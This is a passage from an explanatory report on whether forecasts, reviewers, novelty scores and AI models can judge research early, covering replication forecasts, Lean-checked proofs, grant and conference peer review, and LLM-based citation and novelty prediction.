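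The table slightly overstates the systems' performance, because it uses the model from each team that turned out to score best. In *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, the Center says that automated forecasts need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a practical way of evaluating research. People do not always reach that standard either. In Chandrashekar and colleagues' study, the markets scored 0.22 and the survey 0.24, although these scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because the claims were different.

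### Can language models predict new experiments?

Language models have done better at the related task of predicting what an experiment will find. If a model could predict well without seeing the results, a published finding that differed sharply from its prediction would deserve a closer look.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments in a 2024 working paper, a version of which *Nature* published in 2026. They gave the model the text that participants had seen, asked it how people with various backgrounds would answer, and used the differences in average answers between experimental conditions as predicted effects. These correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, which was at least as good as human forecasts. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained, so GPT-4 was not simply remembering the results.

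In 2024, Luo and colleagues compared language models with 171 neuroscience experts at picking the real abstract of a study from two versions, one of which had altered results. The models were right 81% of the time on average, and the experts 63%. This task is easier than predicting a result without any options to choose from, but the experts had the same advantage.

These studies used models that are now old. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a July 2026 analysis which found that AI models had probably become as accurate as superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on a general test of predicting future events. Newer models may therefore also predict the results of experiments better than GPT-4 did.

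The correlation between predicted and actual effects can be high even when the predicted effects are the wrong size. If a model predicted every effect to be exactly twice as large as it really was, the correlation would still be 1. Realistic answers do not show that a model can estimate effects either, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues in its title. A model might correctly predict that 60% of people support a policy and still be wrong about whether a particular message changes their minds.

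That objection limits what one can conclude from *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, in which Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies the model had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before the training and 13% better than GPT-4o's. This is progress at simulating participants, but a better match to the distribution of answers doesn't guarantee a better estimate of a treatment's effect.

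Forecasts are also particularly weak at judging new research, because models and people both learn from past results and tend to doubt a correct finding that contradicts those results. When a surprising experiment gets a low forecast, it is therefore better to repeat the experiment than to reject it.

### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians can get a definite answer about whether a proof is valid, without forecasting. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The outcome of the check doesn't depend on the author's reputation or on whether any expert has read the proof.

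It can take people years to check a long proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After several years, the referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and colleagues completed a computer-checked version in 2014.

Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, took one day, so the result was known to be valid before citations could accumulate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification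 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), also confirmed the result.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out the word "primes", Lean would accept a trivial proof of the wrong statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's main library, so mathematicians could inspect the wording before there was a proof.

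The same method is now part of other major announcements. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had already written its results in Lean (*Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026).

Certifying a proof establishes that the theorem is true, but not what mathematicians can learn from the proof. They still have to work out which ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are new, whether a simpler argument exists, and what else the methods can prove. Judging the proof's importance will therefore take much longer than judging its validity did.

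Empirical researchers cannot validate their results this way. An economist can use Lean to show that a conclusion follows from a model's assumptions, but needs data to find out whether those assumptions describe a real economy.

### What a replication forecast leaves out

Nearly all the evidence on replication forecasts comes from social and behavioural experiments, many of which researchers can repeat cheaply with students or online volunteers. Forecasts might be more or less accurate for ten-year clinical trials, or for cell biology, where a replication can depend on laboratory skills that are hard to copy.

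Forecasts of replication also don't measure a result's importance. An experiment showing that people prefer $20 to $10 would replicate almost every time, but nobody would learn anything from it. A journal that selected papers only for their chance of replicating would publish many results like this.

A result can replicate even when researchers have misunderstood it. Other laboratories did produce the strange liquid that Soviet scientists had reported as polywater, so a prediction market on replication would have paid those who bet on success in 1969. Chemical analysis of the liquid exposed the mistake, but the market would have covered only whether other laboratories could make the liquid, not what it contained.

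## Can reviewers and funders tell early which work will matter?

Reviewers can often recognise weak papers and proposals early, but they are much less able to tell which of the stronger ones will have the most influence. Recognising weak work is enough for a journal that wants to avoid the worst half of its submissions, but not for a funder with money for ten of a hundred good proposals. Most studies of reviewers use later citations as the outcome, so they test whether reviewers can predict attention rather than quality.

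### Grant scores at the National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to score research proposals. Each proposal gets a percentile that shows how it ranks among the others the panel has reviewed, with 0 being the best. The NIH mostly funds proposals in that order until the money runs out.

In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of 137,215 funded grants with what the grants later produced. Grants that scored about ten points worse produced 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. Li and Agha compared grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' earlier papers, grants and institutions. So the panels had noticed something a funder could not have learned from an applicant's CV. Another economist, Lars Lefgren, took the study to mean that reviewers "do on average have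 a clue", as quoted in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, scores explained less than 1% of the variation in citations, and 17% of the grants with a perfect score of 0 produced no citations. If you picked one grant at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

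The two findings are compatible. Fang and colleagues found that each extra point went with 9.6 fewer citations, so grants with scores of 5 and 15 would differ by 96 citations on average. That is a large difference, since the average grant in Li and Agha's data had 291 citations. But the standard deviation of citations, a measure of how widely grants vary, was about 610. The correlation follows from these numbers:

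r = slope × spread of scores / spread of citations = 9.6 × 5.6 / 610 ≈ 0.09

Squaring this correlation shows that scores explain about 0.8% of the variation. In Li and Agha's wider sample, the spread of scores was 10.2 instead of 5.6. If nothing else changed, the correlation would rise to about 0.16 and the share explained to about 2.5%. The wider sample therefore makes scores look about three times as informative, but still weak for judging a single grant. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether an average difference or an individual forecast matters more.

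Fang and colleagues also report that scores from 3 to 20 were not significantly better than the scores just below them. This is weak evidence, because neighbouring scores should differ by only about ten citations, and with roughly 4,900 grants at each score, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 12.

Fang and colleagues have a better objection to the correlation between review scores and citations. Citations per paper have risen over the decades while the NIH has become more selective, so recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. This could exaggerate the correlation in their own estimate, which didn't adjust for the year, but it can't explain the one Li and Agha found after adjusting for it.

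Two smaller NIH studies had found little predictive power, according to *Research Funding*, an article that argues for choosing among good proposals partly by lottery. One covered just over 400 grants, too few to reliably detect a correlation of 0.09, but the other covered 1,492, which was probably enough.

Fang and colleagues also favour a lottery among the top 20% of proposals. Choosing at random between two applicants in that group would pick the one whose grant will be cited more almost as often as choosing by score. Over thousands of grants, small average differences would add up to a larger loss, which a funder would have to weigh against the reviewers' time saved. Panels would still need to screen the proposals first. The NIH data can't show how well they do that, because both analyses left out unfunded proposals. Li and Agha excluded them because funding itself helps researchers produce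 papers.

### What happens to papers that journals reject

Rejected papers often appear in other journals, so researchers can compare them with accepted ones. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* describes a study by Kyle Siler and colleagues of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. On average, accepted papers received more citations than rejected ones, and papers rejected after review received more than papers rejected without review. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

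This result doesn't show a bias against outstanding work. Statsguy's *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* points out that the journals accepted only 6.2% of submissions. If each of the 14 papers had the same chance as any other submission, the journals would have rejected all of them with probability 0.938¹⁴, or about 40%.

The rejection of all 14 papers counts against the idea that the journals were good at spotting work that would matter. If these papers had been five times as likely as others to be accepted, the chance of the journals rejecting all of them would have been below 1%. Editors were mostly responsible, since reviewers saw only two of the papers. An editor may turn away a good paper because it doesn't suit the journal's readers.

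Ecology journals seem fairly good at screening out papers that will be cited less. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, asked authors about the submission history of 10,580 published papers. Only 3.8% of rejected papers later received more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. By definition, about half of the journal's own articles exceed that median.

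Part of this gap arises because most rejected papers moved to less prominent journals, where a paper of the same merit would probably be cited less. A fairer comparison is with other papers in the journal that published them. Rejected papers that moved to a journal of similar standing received 16% fewer citations than the median paper published there without an earlier rejection, so the editors had apparently noticed a real but modest difference.

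*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, a study of one social simulation journal, found a larger gap. Accepted articles averaged 34.4 citations, while rejected papers that later appeared in other journals averaged 13.7. Journal prestige probably doesn't explain the gap, because 57% of the rejected papers had gone to journals with a higher impact factor.

### The NeurIPS experiment

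Conferences are the main place of publication in machine learning, and one of them has tested its own reviewers directly. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
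|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on about 37.5%, so the committees agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, after submissions had grown more than fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the two committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would again have changed with a different committee. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 for talks or other special recognition and the other chose 25, but only three papers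 were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

Differences of opinion between reviewers explain much of this inconsistency. Cortes and Lawrence model a score as the sum of three parts:

score = f + b + e

Here f is the part of the judgement that all reviewers of the paper share, b is how generous the reviewer generally is, and e is that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. Their estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion.

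Averaging three reviews should reduce the effect of personal opinion. With the model's estimates, the average scores of two committees should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, but the observed correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which would make their opinions look more widely shared than they were.

Evidence from later conferences fits that explanation. Discussion can bring a paper's reviewers closer to agreement with each other without bringing them much closer to the view of another committee. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 in 2025 after authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers. But in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment,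 discussion raised the correlation between committees only from 0.575 to 0.586.

### Do reviewers' scores predict later citations?

Two committees can agree perfectly and still choose the wrong papers. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that both accept papers based on the length of their reference lists. They therefore looked up the papers' citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which could easily be chance. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

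The contrast is partly due to a restricted range, as with the NIH grants. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrower range of scores weakens the correlation with citations. If scores were normally distributed and equally informative throughout, a correlation of 0.22 in the bottom three quarters would shrink to about 0.15 in the top quarter. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below that, so reviewers probably also found it harder to rank the strong papers.

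Other ratings predicted citations slightly better. Reviewers' separate ratings of potential impact had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers, and their confidence in their own reviews had the highest correlation, 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers may also find easier to use. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

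In 2023, researchers asked authors submitting to ICML, a third machine-learning conference, to rank their own papers. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, then tracked the papers' citations for 16 months. The table compares each author's highest and lowest papers, first by the author's own ranking and then by the reviewers' final scores.

| Papers | Author's top choice | Author's bottom choice | Highest review score | Lowest review score |
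|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.4 citations | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected | 12.4 citations | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Only the differences between authors' choices were too large to attribute to chance. Authors may know which of their ideas matter most, but they may also promote their favourite papers more, which would raise citations without showing better judgement. ICML rejected seven of the 22 papers that received more than 150 citations.

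Reviewers did better in a small ICLR sample. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), which covered 126 papers, the ten with the best human scores included five of the 13 most cited. Picking ten at random would have found about one. Most of the AI reviewing methods in the study found one or two. Some of the reviewers' success could come from the attention that highly rated papers receive at the conference.

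Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, instead measured whether a paper changed the direction of later research. Across 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, this measure had essentially no correlation with review scores. However, it relied on citation links between ICLR papers, and the most recent papers had little time to influence later work. It also gave low scores to some award-winning papers whose successors stayed close to earlier work, so the near-zero correlation may reflect flaws in the measure as well as in the reviewers' judgment.

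### Why crowded conferences make ranking harder

As a conference grows, its reviews can become less reliable for selecting papers even if individual reviewers don't become less consistent. ICLR reviewed 4,833 papers for its 2023 conference and 40,458 for 2027. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the correlation between two first-round reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19. Reviewers disagreed no more about individual papers in 2025 than in 2023, but fewer papers stood out and more scored near the acceptance line, where a small difference of opinion can decide the outcome.

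In their simulations, a paper in the top tenth had a one in eight chance of rejection in 2023 and a one in four chance in 2027. The weakest papers were still usually rejected. Most of the decline in the final year came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. "Top" here means that many independent reviewers would rate the paper highly, so the simulations show how reliably a conference accepts papers that reviewers like, not whether those papers later prove important.

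Adding reviews would help only a little. Going from about three reviews per paper to 3.9 would take some 50 years of working time and increase the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%.

### Do reviewers mark down novel proposals?

Reviewers may also give lower scores to proposals for new lines of research. In a 2016 study, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Because the assignment was random, the pattern can't have arisen from harsh evaluators choosing to review novel work.

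Evaluators who give novel proposals lower scores may be right to do so. Jian Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers are more likely than others to end up among the least cited as well as the most cited, so an evaluator might reasonably consider a novel proposal riskier. To show that the evaluators were wrong, someone would have to carry out the proposals they marked down and look at the results.

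Funders can also disadvantage novel proposals by averaging scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader note in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that novel ideas are less likely to receive consistently high ratings. If three reviewers give one proposal 7, 7 and 7 and another 10, 9 and 1, a funder that ranks by averages will choose the first, which averages 7, over the second, which averages about 6.7. A funder looking for rare successes might prefer the second, unless the low score reflects a fatal flaw that the other reviewers missed.

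Li and Agha found that, among funded NIH grants, a panel score about ten points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%, a larger drop than for citations overall. The panels therefore did not seem to avoid every project with a chance of exceptional success. But the data exclude any novel proposals the panels rejected.

### Judging an idea before anyone has tried it

A grant panel has to guess the results that a reviewer of a finished paper can examine. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how much difference this makes in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They used 43 ideas for research on language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI system. Experts had rated the ideas in an earlier survey, before anyone tried them. Each idea was then assigned at random to a researcher, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Other experts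 reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work was done and slightly lower afterward, although the final differences were small enough to be chance when each idea counted once. The human ideas' average scores were more stable, but reviewers may still have ranked those ideas incorrectly. Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most comparisons, so some ideas could have risen and others fallen without changing the average much.

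The reviewers' comments suggest why. Many assumed a method would work when they judged only the idea. Once they could see experiments, they noticed poor results, missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing requirements. The researchers replaced planned human evaluations with automatic ones in six of the AI projects, but excluding those projects did not change the main result.

The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so we can learn little about current AI from the comparison with humans. The difficulty for reviewers is more general, although the evidence comes only from small projects on prompting language models. Grant panels usually know more than these reviewers did, because they can consider the applicant's record and any preliminary results. A small pilot study would give panels some of the information these reviewers lacked.

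### What citations leave out

Judging reviewers by citations can make them look worse than they are. A NeurIPS score is partly a judgement of rigour, and rigour need not bring citations. A reviewer who correctly preferred a careful paper to a flawed but exciting one would count as wrong if the exciting paper was cited more. Short citation windows add to the problem because highly novel papers tend to gain citations late. A reviewer who recognised such a paper might still appear wrong after 16 months.

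Citations can also overstate how well reviewers predict which work will matter. Acceptance by a prominent journal brings readers, and a grant pays for work that others can cite, so either decision may help produce the success that seems to justify it. This matters most for evidence about screening, which usually compares accepted papers with rejected ones. Comparisons within one group, such as funded grants, avoid most of this problem but are limited by the restricted range.

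Reviewers and citing authors often belong to the same community and may share its preferences. If a panel rejects an unfamiliar idea and the field later ignores a paper on it, the lack of citations is weak evidence that the panel was right. Patents provide a more independent check, because private firms hold most of the patents that build on NIH research and use results for different reasons than academic authors do. Li and Agha found that better review scores also predicted more patents, which suggests that the panels could recognise some practical importance, at least on average.

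## Can novelty scores and AI models pick out important papers at publication?

AI models can often predict at publication which of two papers will attract more citations, if the difference turns out to be large. They are much less reliable at finding the few papers that will stand out most. Researchers also test novelty scores and citation forecasts against experts' opinions or early attention, so these tests provide little direct evidence about whether the methods identify important papers.

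### Scoring unusual combinations of journals

Older novelty scores rely on a paper's reference list. The best known comes from Brian Uzzi and colleagues, who analysed 17.9 million papers in 2013. They reasoned that authors who cite two journals that rarely appear together are probably combining knowledge in an unusual way. Their calculation has four steps:

1. List every pair of references in the paper and replace each reference with the journal it appeared in. A paper with n references has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five references give ten pairs.
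2. Count how often papers from the same year cite each pair of journals together.
3. Estimate how often this would happen by chance. A computer shuffles the citations among papers several times, without changing how many references each paper makes, how many citations it receives or the years involved.
4. Compare the two counts:

z = (actual count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

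Suppose papers cite two journals together 50 times in a year, while the shuffled versions average 80 with a standard deviation of 10. Then z is −3, and the pair is unusual. A pair with a high positive z is conventional, because papers cite the two journals together much more often than they would by chance.

Uzzi and colleagues then reduce each paper to two numbers. The median z-score shows how conventional the paper is overall, and the tenth percentile shows how unusual its rarest combinations are. If a paper's ten pairs have z-scores of −3, 1, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30, its median is 9 and its tenth percentile is −3. It is mostly conventional but has one unusual pair. In their data, about 9% of papers like this were among the most cited 5%, nearly double the average rate.

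Anyone can calculate this score on the day a paper appears, but as Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023) point out in *Tracing the Endless Scientific Frontier in Publication Text*, references show what authors drew on, not what they contributed. These scores also overlap with interdisciplinarity. A routine study that applies statistics to archaeology could score as highly novel, while a startling discovery in chemistry that cites only the usual chemistry papers would not.

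### The disruption index has to wait for citations

The disruption index, which came up earlier in connection with team size, is sometimes grouped with novelty scores. It measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it was built on:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and k is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1. All three counts come from later papers, so the index has no meaningful value at publication and can change a lot afterwards, as in this invented example.

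| Years since publication | i | j | k | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 90 | 0.35 |

The disruption index is therefore a trailing indicator. It may help historians see which papers redirected a field, but funders can't use it to judge last month's papers. The dispute over what it measures was still not fully resolved in October 2026, according to Curry's *Meta Morsels 3* (2026).

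### Do the scores agree with what authors call novel?

*State of the Art of Novelty Indicators* (Shibayama and colleagues, 2026) checked several novelty scores against researchers' opinions of their own papers. The survey covered 2,226 papers in the natural sciences, medicine and engineering. Respondents said whether their paper had created, discovered or explained something new, whether other work could have replaced it, and whether it contradicted the mainstream view.

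The scores agreed only weakly with authors' accounts of whether their own papers were novel. If a paper had a 50% probability of being novel by its authors' account, a rise of one standard deviation in Uzzi and colleagues' score would increase that to about 52%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same rise in a later version of the journal-pair score would increase it to 54%. The best result, 57%, came from a score that measures how much a paper's text differs from earlier papers. No single score captured every kind of novelty. Shibayama and colleagues say existing scores handle papers that contradict the mainstream poorly, and a reader looking for neglected new ideas would particularly want to find those papers.

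The survey is an imperfect standard too, because authors may overrate their own work and only 9.3% of those invited replied. But the disruption index agreed with their answers no better than scores available at publication did, which suggests that waiting doesn't help much in recognising novelty.

The disruption index did better in a second test, in which Shibayama and colleagues matched 684 papers by Nobel laureates with other papers from the same year and journal. A higher disruption score multiplied the odds that a paper was the laureate's by 6.7, compared with 1.4 for the journal-pair score and 5.6 for new combinations of phrases, which anyone can count at publication. But the laureates' papers date from 1887 to 2010, so the disruption index could draw on decades of citations, some of which the prize may have attracted.

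### The Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge

In September 2025 the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how research works, launched a competition to predict how experts would rate a paper's novelty. The University of Sussex and the research institute RAND Europe designed it. *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot novel research* (Anajama, 2026) reports that over 41,000 experts assessed 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines. Thirty teams then submitted scores for the papers.

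The organisers did not define novelty in advance, so experts could reward a new theory, method, dataset or discovery. Demes (2026) reports in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?* that the experts received the full text of each paper, the teams never saw the ratings, and the judges did not know which team had submitted which scores. These precautions would have made it hard for a team to fit its system to the experts' ratings.

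A team from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany won £300,000 to develop its system, LENS (LLM-Evaluated Novelty and Significance). LENS uses a large language model in three stages:

- The model reads the paper and some of the works it cites, and reconstructs what researchers knew at the time and which questions were open.
- It identifies what the paper adds, such as an original method, a surprising result or the solution to an unsolved problem.
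- It collects arguments for and against the paper's novelty, weighs them, and produces a score from 0 to 100 with a range of uncertainty and a written justification.

This idea of novelty is broader than having an unusual reference list. Samuel Kieling, one of the developers, says in the team's press release, *AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026), that novelty is more than dissimilarity and that a work's contribution to scientific progress is what matters. A high score therefore combines novelty with a guess about importance, which may be what a funder wants but makes the score harder to interpret.

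The press release says that LENS came first on all criteria, while Demes says it came first on most. The press release also gives a different total for the dataset, 100,000 papers, possibly because teams had to score more papers than the experts rated. More importantly, neither Anajama nor Demes gives a figure for how closely LENS matched the experts, or for how closely the experts matched each other, so coming first among 30 entries doesn't show how good LENS was.

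The second missing figure limits how well any system could do. If two experts' ratings of the same papers have a correlation of r, a program that perfectly captured the judgement experts share would have a correlation of only √r with one expert's ratings. If r is 0.25, that maximum is 0.5, so a program with a correlation of 0.35 would predict an expert's ratings better than another expert could, but still fall well short of the maximum.

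That would fit the comments of the people who ran the competition. Sarah Otner, who led the project at Sussex, said the aim was to model what "noisy, disagreeable humans" do. Ben Steyn of the Metascience Unit said a computer can detect the consensus among experts more reliably than an individual can. Both statements could be true even if experts agree very little. Also, if most experts rated only one or two papers, a typical paper had only one or two ratings, and an average of so few reflects a lot of personal opinion.

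Even perfect agreement with the experts would not show that a program can pick out important papers. The papers were recent, so nobody yet knows which will prove important. The competition tested whether a program can reproduce experts' first impressions, and evidence from grant panels and conferences suggests that these impressions poorly predict which good papers will have the most influence.

The Metascience Unit, one of the competition's organisers, hopes to build a validated set of indicators for novelty, rigour and impact, but has not committed to using them in funding decisions, according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026). OpenAlex, a free database of research, asked its users in September 2026 whether it should publish novelty scores. Demes notes that the competition tested LENS only on journal articles, and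 that running a language model over hundreds of millions of works would be expensive.

### Novelty or general quality?

An AI system can match reviewers' novelty ratings without measuring novelty if reviewers tend to rate good papers as novel. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found evidence of this at ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers rated novelty separately in 2022 and 2023. From the papers on which reviewers agreed, they took the 100 rated highest for technical novelty and the 100 rated lowest. They built a second sample of 200 from ratings of empirical novelty.

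Most automatic systems did badly even on these easy cases, with rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.18. The exception was RAG-Novelty, in which a language model rates a paper using summaries of similar earlier ones. Its correlations were 0.69 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty. But when Liu and Zhai looked only at papers the conference had accepted, they could not distinguish any system's correlation from zero.

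This disappearance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the samples contained only papers at the extremes of novelty. Liu and Zhai's figures imply that all but one of the accepted papers in each sample came from the high-novelty group. Those papers had similar ratings, so any system would have had little variation to predict. The result shows that novelty and acceptance cannot be separated in these data, but not that RAG-Novelty would fail on a wider range of accepted papers.

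In a second, more damaging check, Liu and Zhai replaced the summaries of related work with those for another paper chosen at random. The correlations stayed at 0.68 and 0.58, although the ratings should have become much less accurate, since a paper is novel only in relation to earlier work. The model's ratings apparently depended on the title and abstract alone, perhaps on how impressive they sounded.

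Liu and Zhai propose testing novelty scores without human ratings, by changing the collection of earlier papers and checking whether the score moves in the right direction. Adding an exact copy of a paper to the collection, for example, should lower that paper's score. Scores based on the distance between texts pass this test almost every time, but they do much worse when the paper's claims are scattered, in different words, across several earlier papers. With a quarter of the claims planted this way, two of the best distance scores fell for only 66% and 53% of papers, so they often miss ideas that have already been published.

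A language model's scores may also depend on how authors describe their work. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, examined 99,245 articles that UK universities had submitted for national assessment. ChatGPT gave higher average quality scores to articles whose abstracts explicitly claimed novelty, and in 30 of 34 subject areas the difference was greatest for originality. Some of those articles were probably more original, so the study can't show that the wording raised the scores. An experiment that added or removed the claims while leaving the research unchanged would be a better test.

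Other comparisons also suggest that general-purpose models are weak judges of new ideas. In a benchmark described in Information Matters' *Can AI Really Understand Scientific Novelty?* (2026), models wrote fluent assessments but struggled with fine distinctions. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a much larger study, in which 6,749 scientists provided 25,139 sets of ratings of AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automatic judges agreed only weakly with the scientists.

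Training on the scientists' ratings helped considerably and brought a fairly small model close to the consistency of human reviewers. But the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was novel. A model that learns to predict their ratings will learn those preferences too.

### Learning from pairs of papers

A program can also try to predict a paper's influence directly instead of scoring its novelty. An early example is DELPHI, which James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2021. It looked for patterns in how biotechnology papers, their authors and their citations were connected, and how those connections changed over time. In a test on past data, it identified 19 of 20 landmark biotechnologies. That figure does not show how many unimportant papers it would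 also have flagged, which matters to an investor choosing from the list.

Language models can make a forecast from a paper's text alone. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations. They matched arXiv papers by subject and approximate date, so that a model couldn't succeed just by picking the older paper or the one from a more heavily cited field. They kept a pair only if the papers' citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 training pairs.

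For each pair, the model is given both papers' titles, abstracts and dates. It makes eight attempts at choosing a paper, writing out its reasoning each time. A correct choice scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0. The training program then adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind above-average attempts more likely. The training doesn't specify what makes a paper good, so the model has to learn which patterns in titles and abstracts go with citations.

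The researchers tested each pair twice, swapping the order of the papers, and gave credit only if the model was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while one that picked one paper at random and kept that choice would score 50%. The table shows the results for their best model.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test (citations) | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
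| Papers from 2025 (citations) | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Conference reviewers' scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints (citations) | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

Training helped in every test, but least in biology, which was missing from the training data. It also helped when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same computer scientist, so the model was not just recognising the work of famous people. But special training may not be necessary. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 81.6% on the main test, and the difference of about one percentage point between it and the trained model could easily be chance.

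### Following the direction of a topic

A second study reached a much less favourable conclusion about language models. Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, tested forecasts on 3,200 arXiv papers from three fast-moving areas of AI research: time series forecasting, sparse attention and image generation. For each month from June 2024 to November 2025, they ranked the papers from the following two months, then compared the ranking with a measure of eventual impact that combined citations, a separate count of influential citations, online attention and GitHub stars (a sign of interest in a paper's software).

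General-purpose language models had rank correlations below 0.25 with this measure, and their results varied so much from month to month that some were close to chance. A small model from Tong and colleagues' project was steadier but also did poorly. Ding and colleagues' method, FAME, averaged between 0.51 and 0.54 in each six-month period, with monthly results from 0.37 to 0.68.

FAME represents each paper's text as a point in a space with many dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. It groups papers into topics and learns how the centre of each topic moves over time. During training, it adjusts the space so that high-impact papers lie ahead of their topic in the direction it is moving. The score for a new paper is

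score = cos θ

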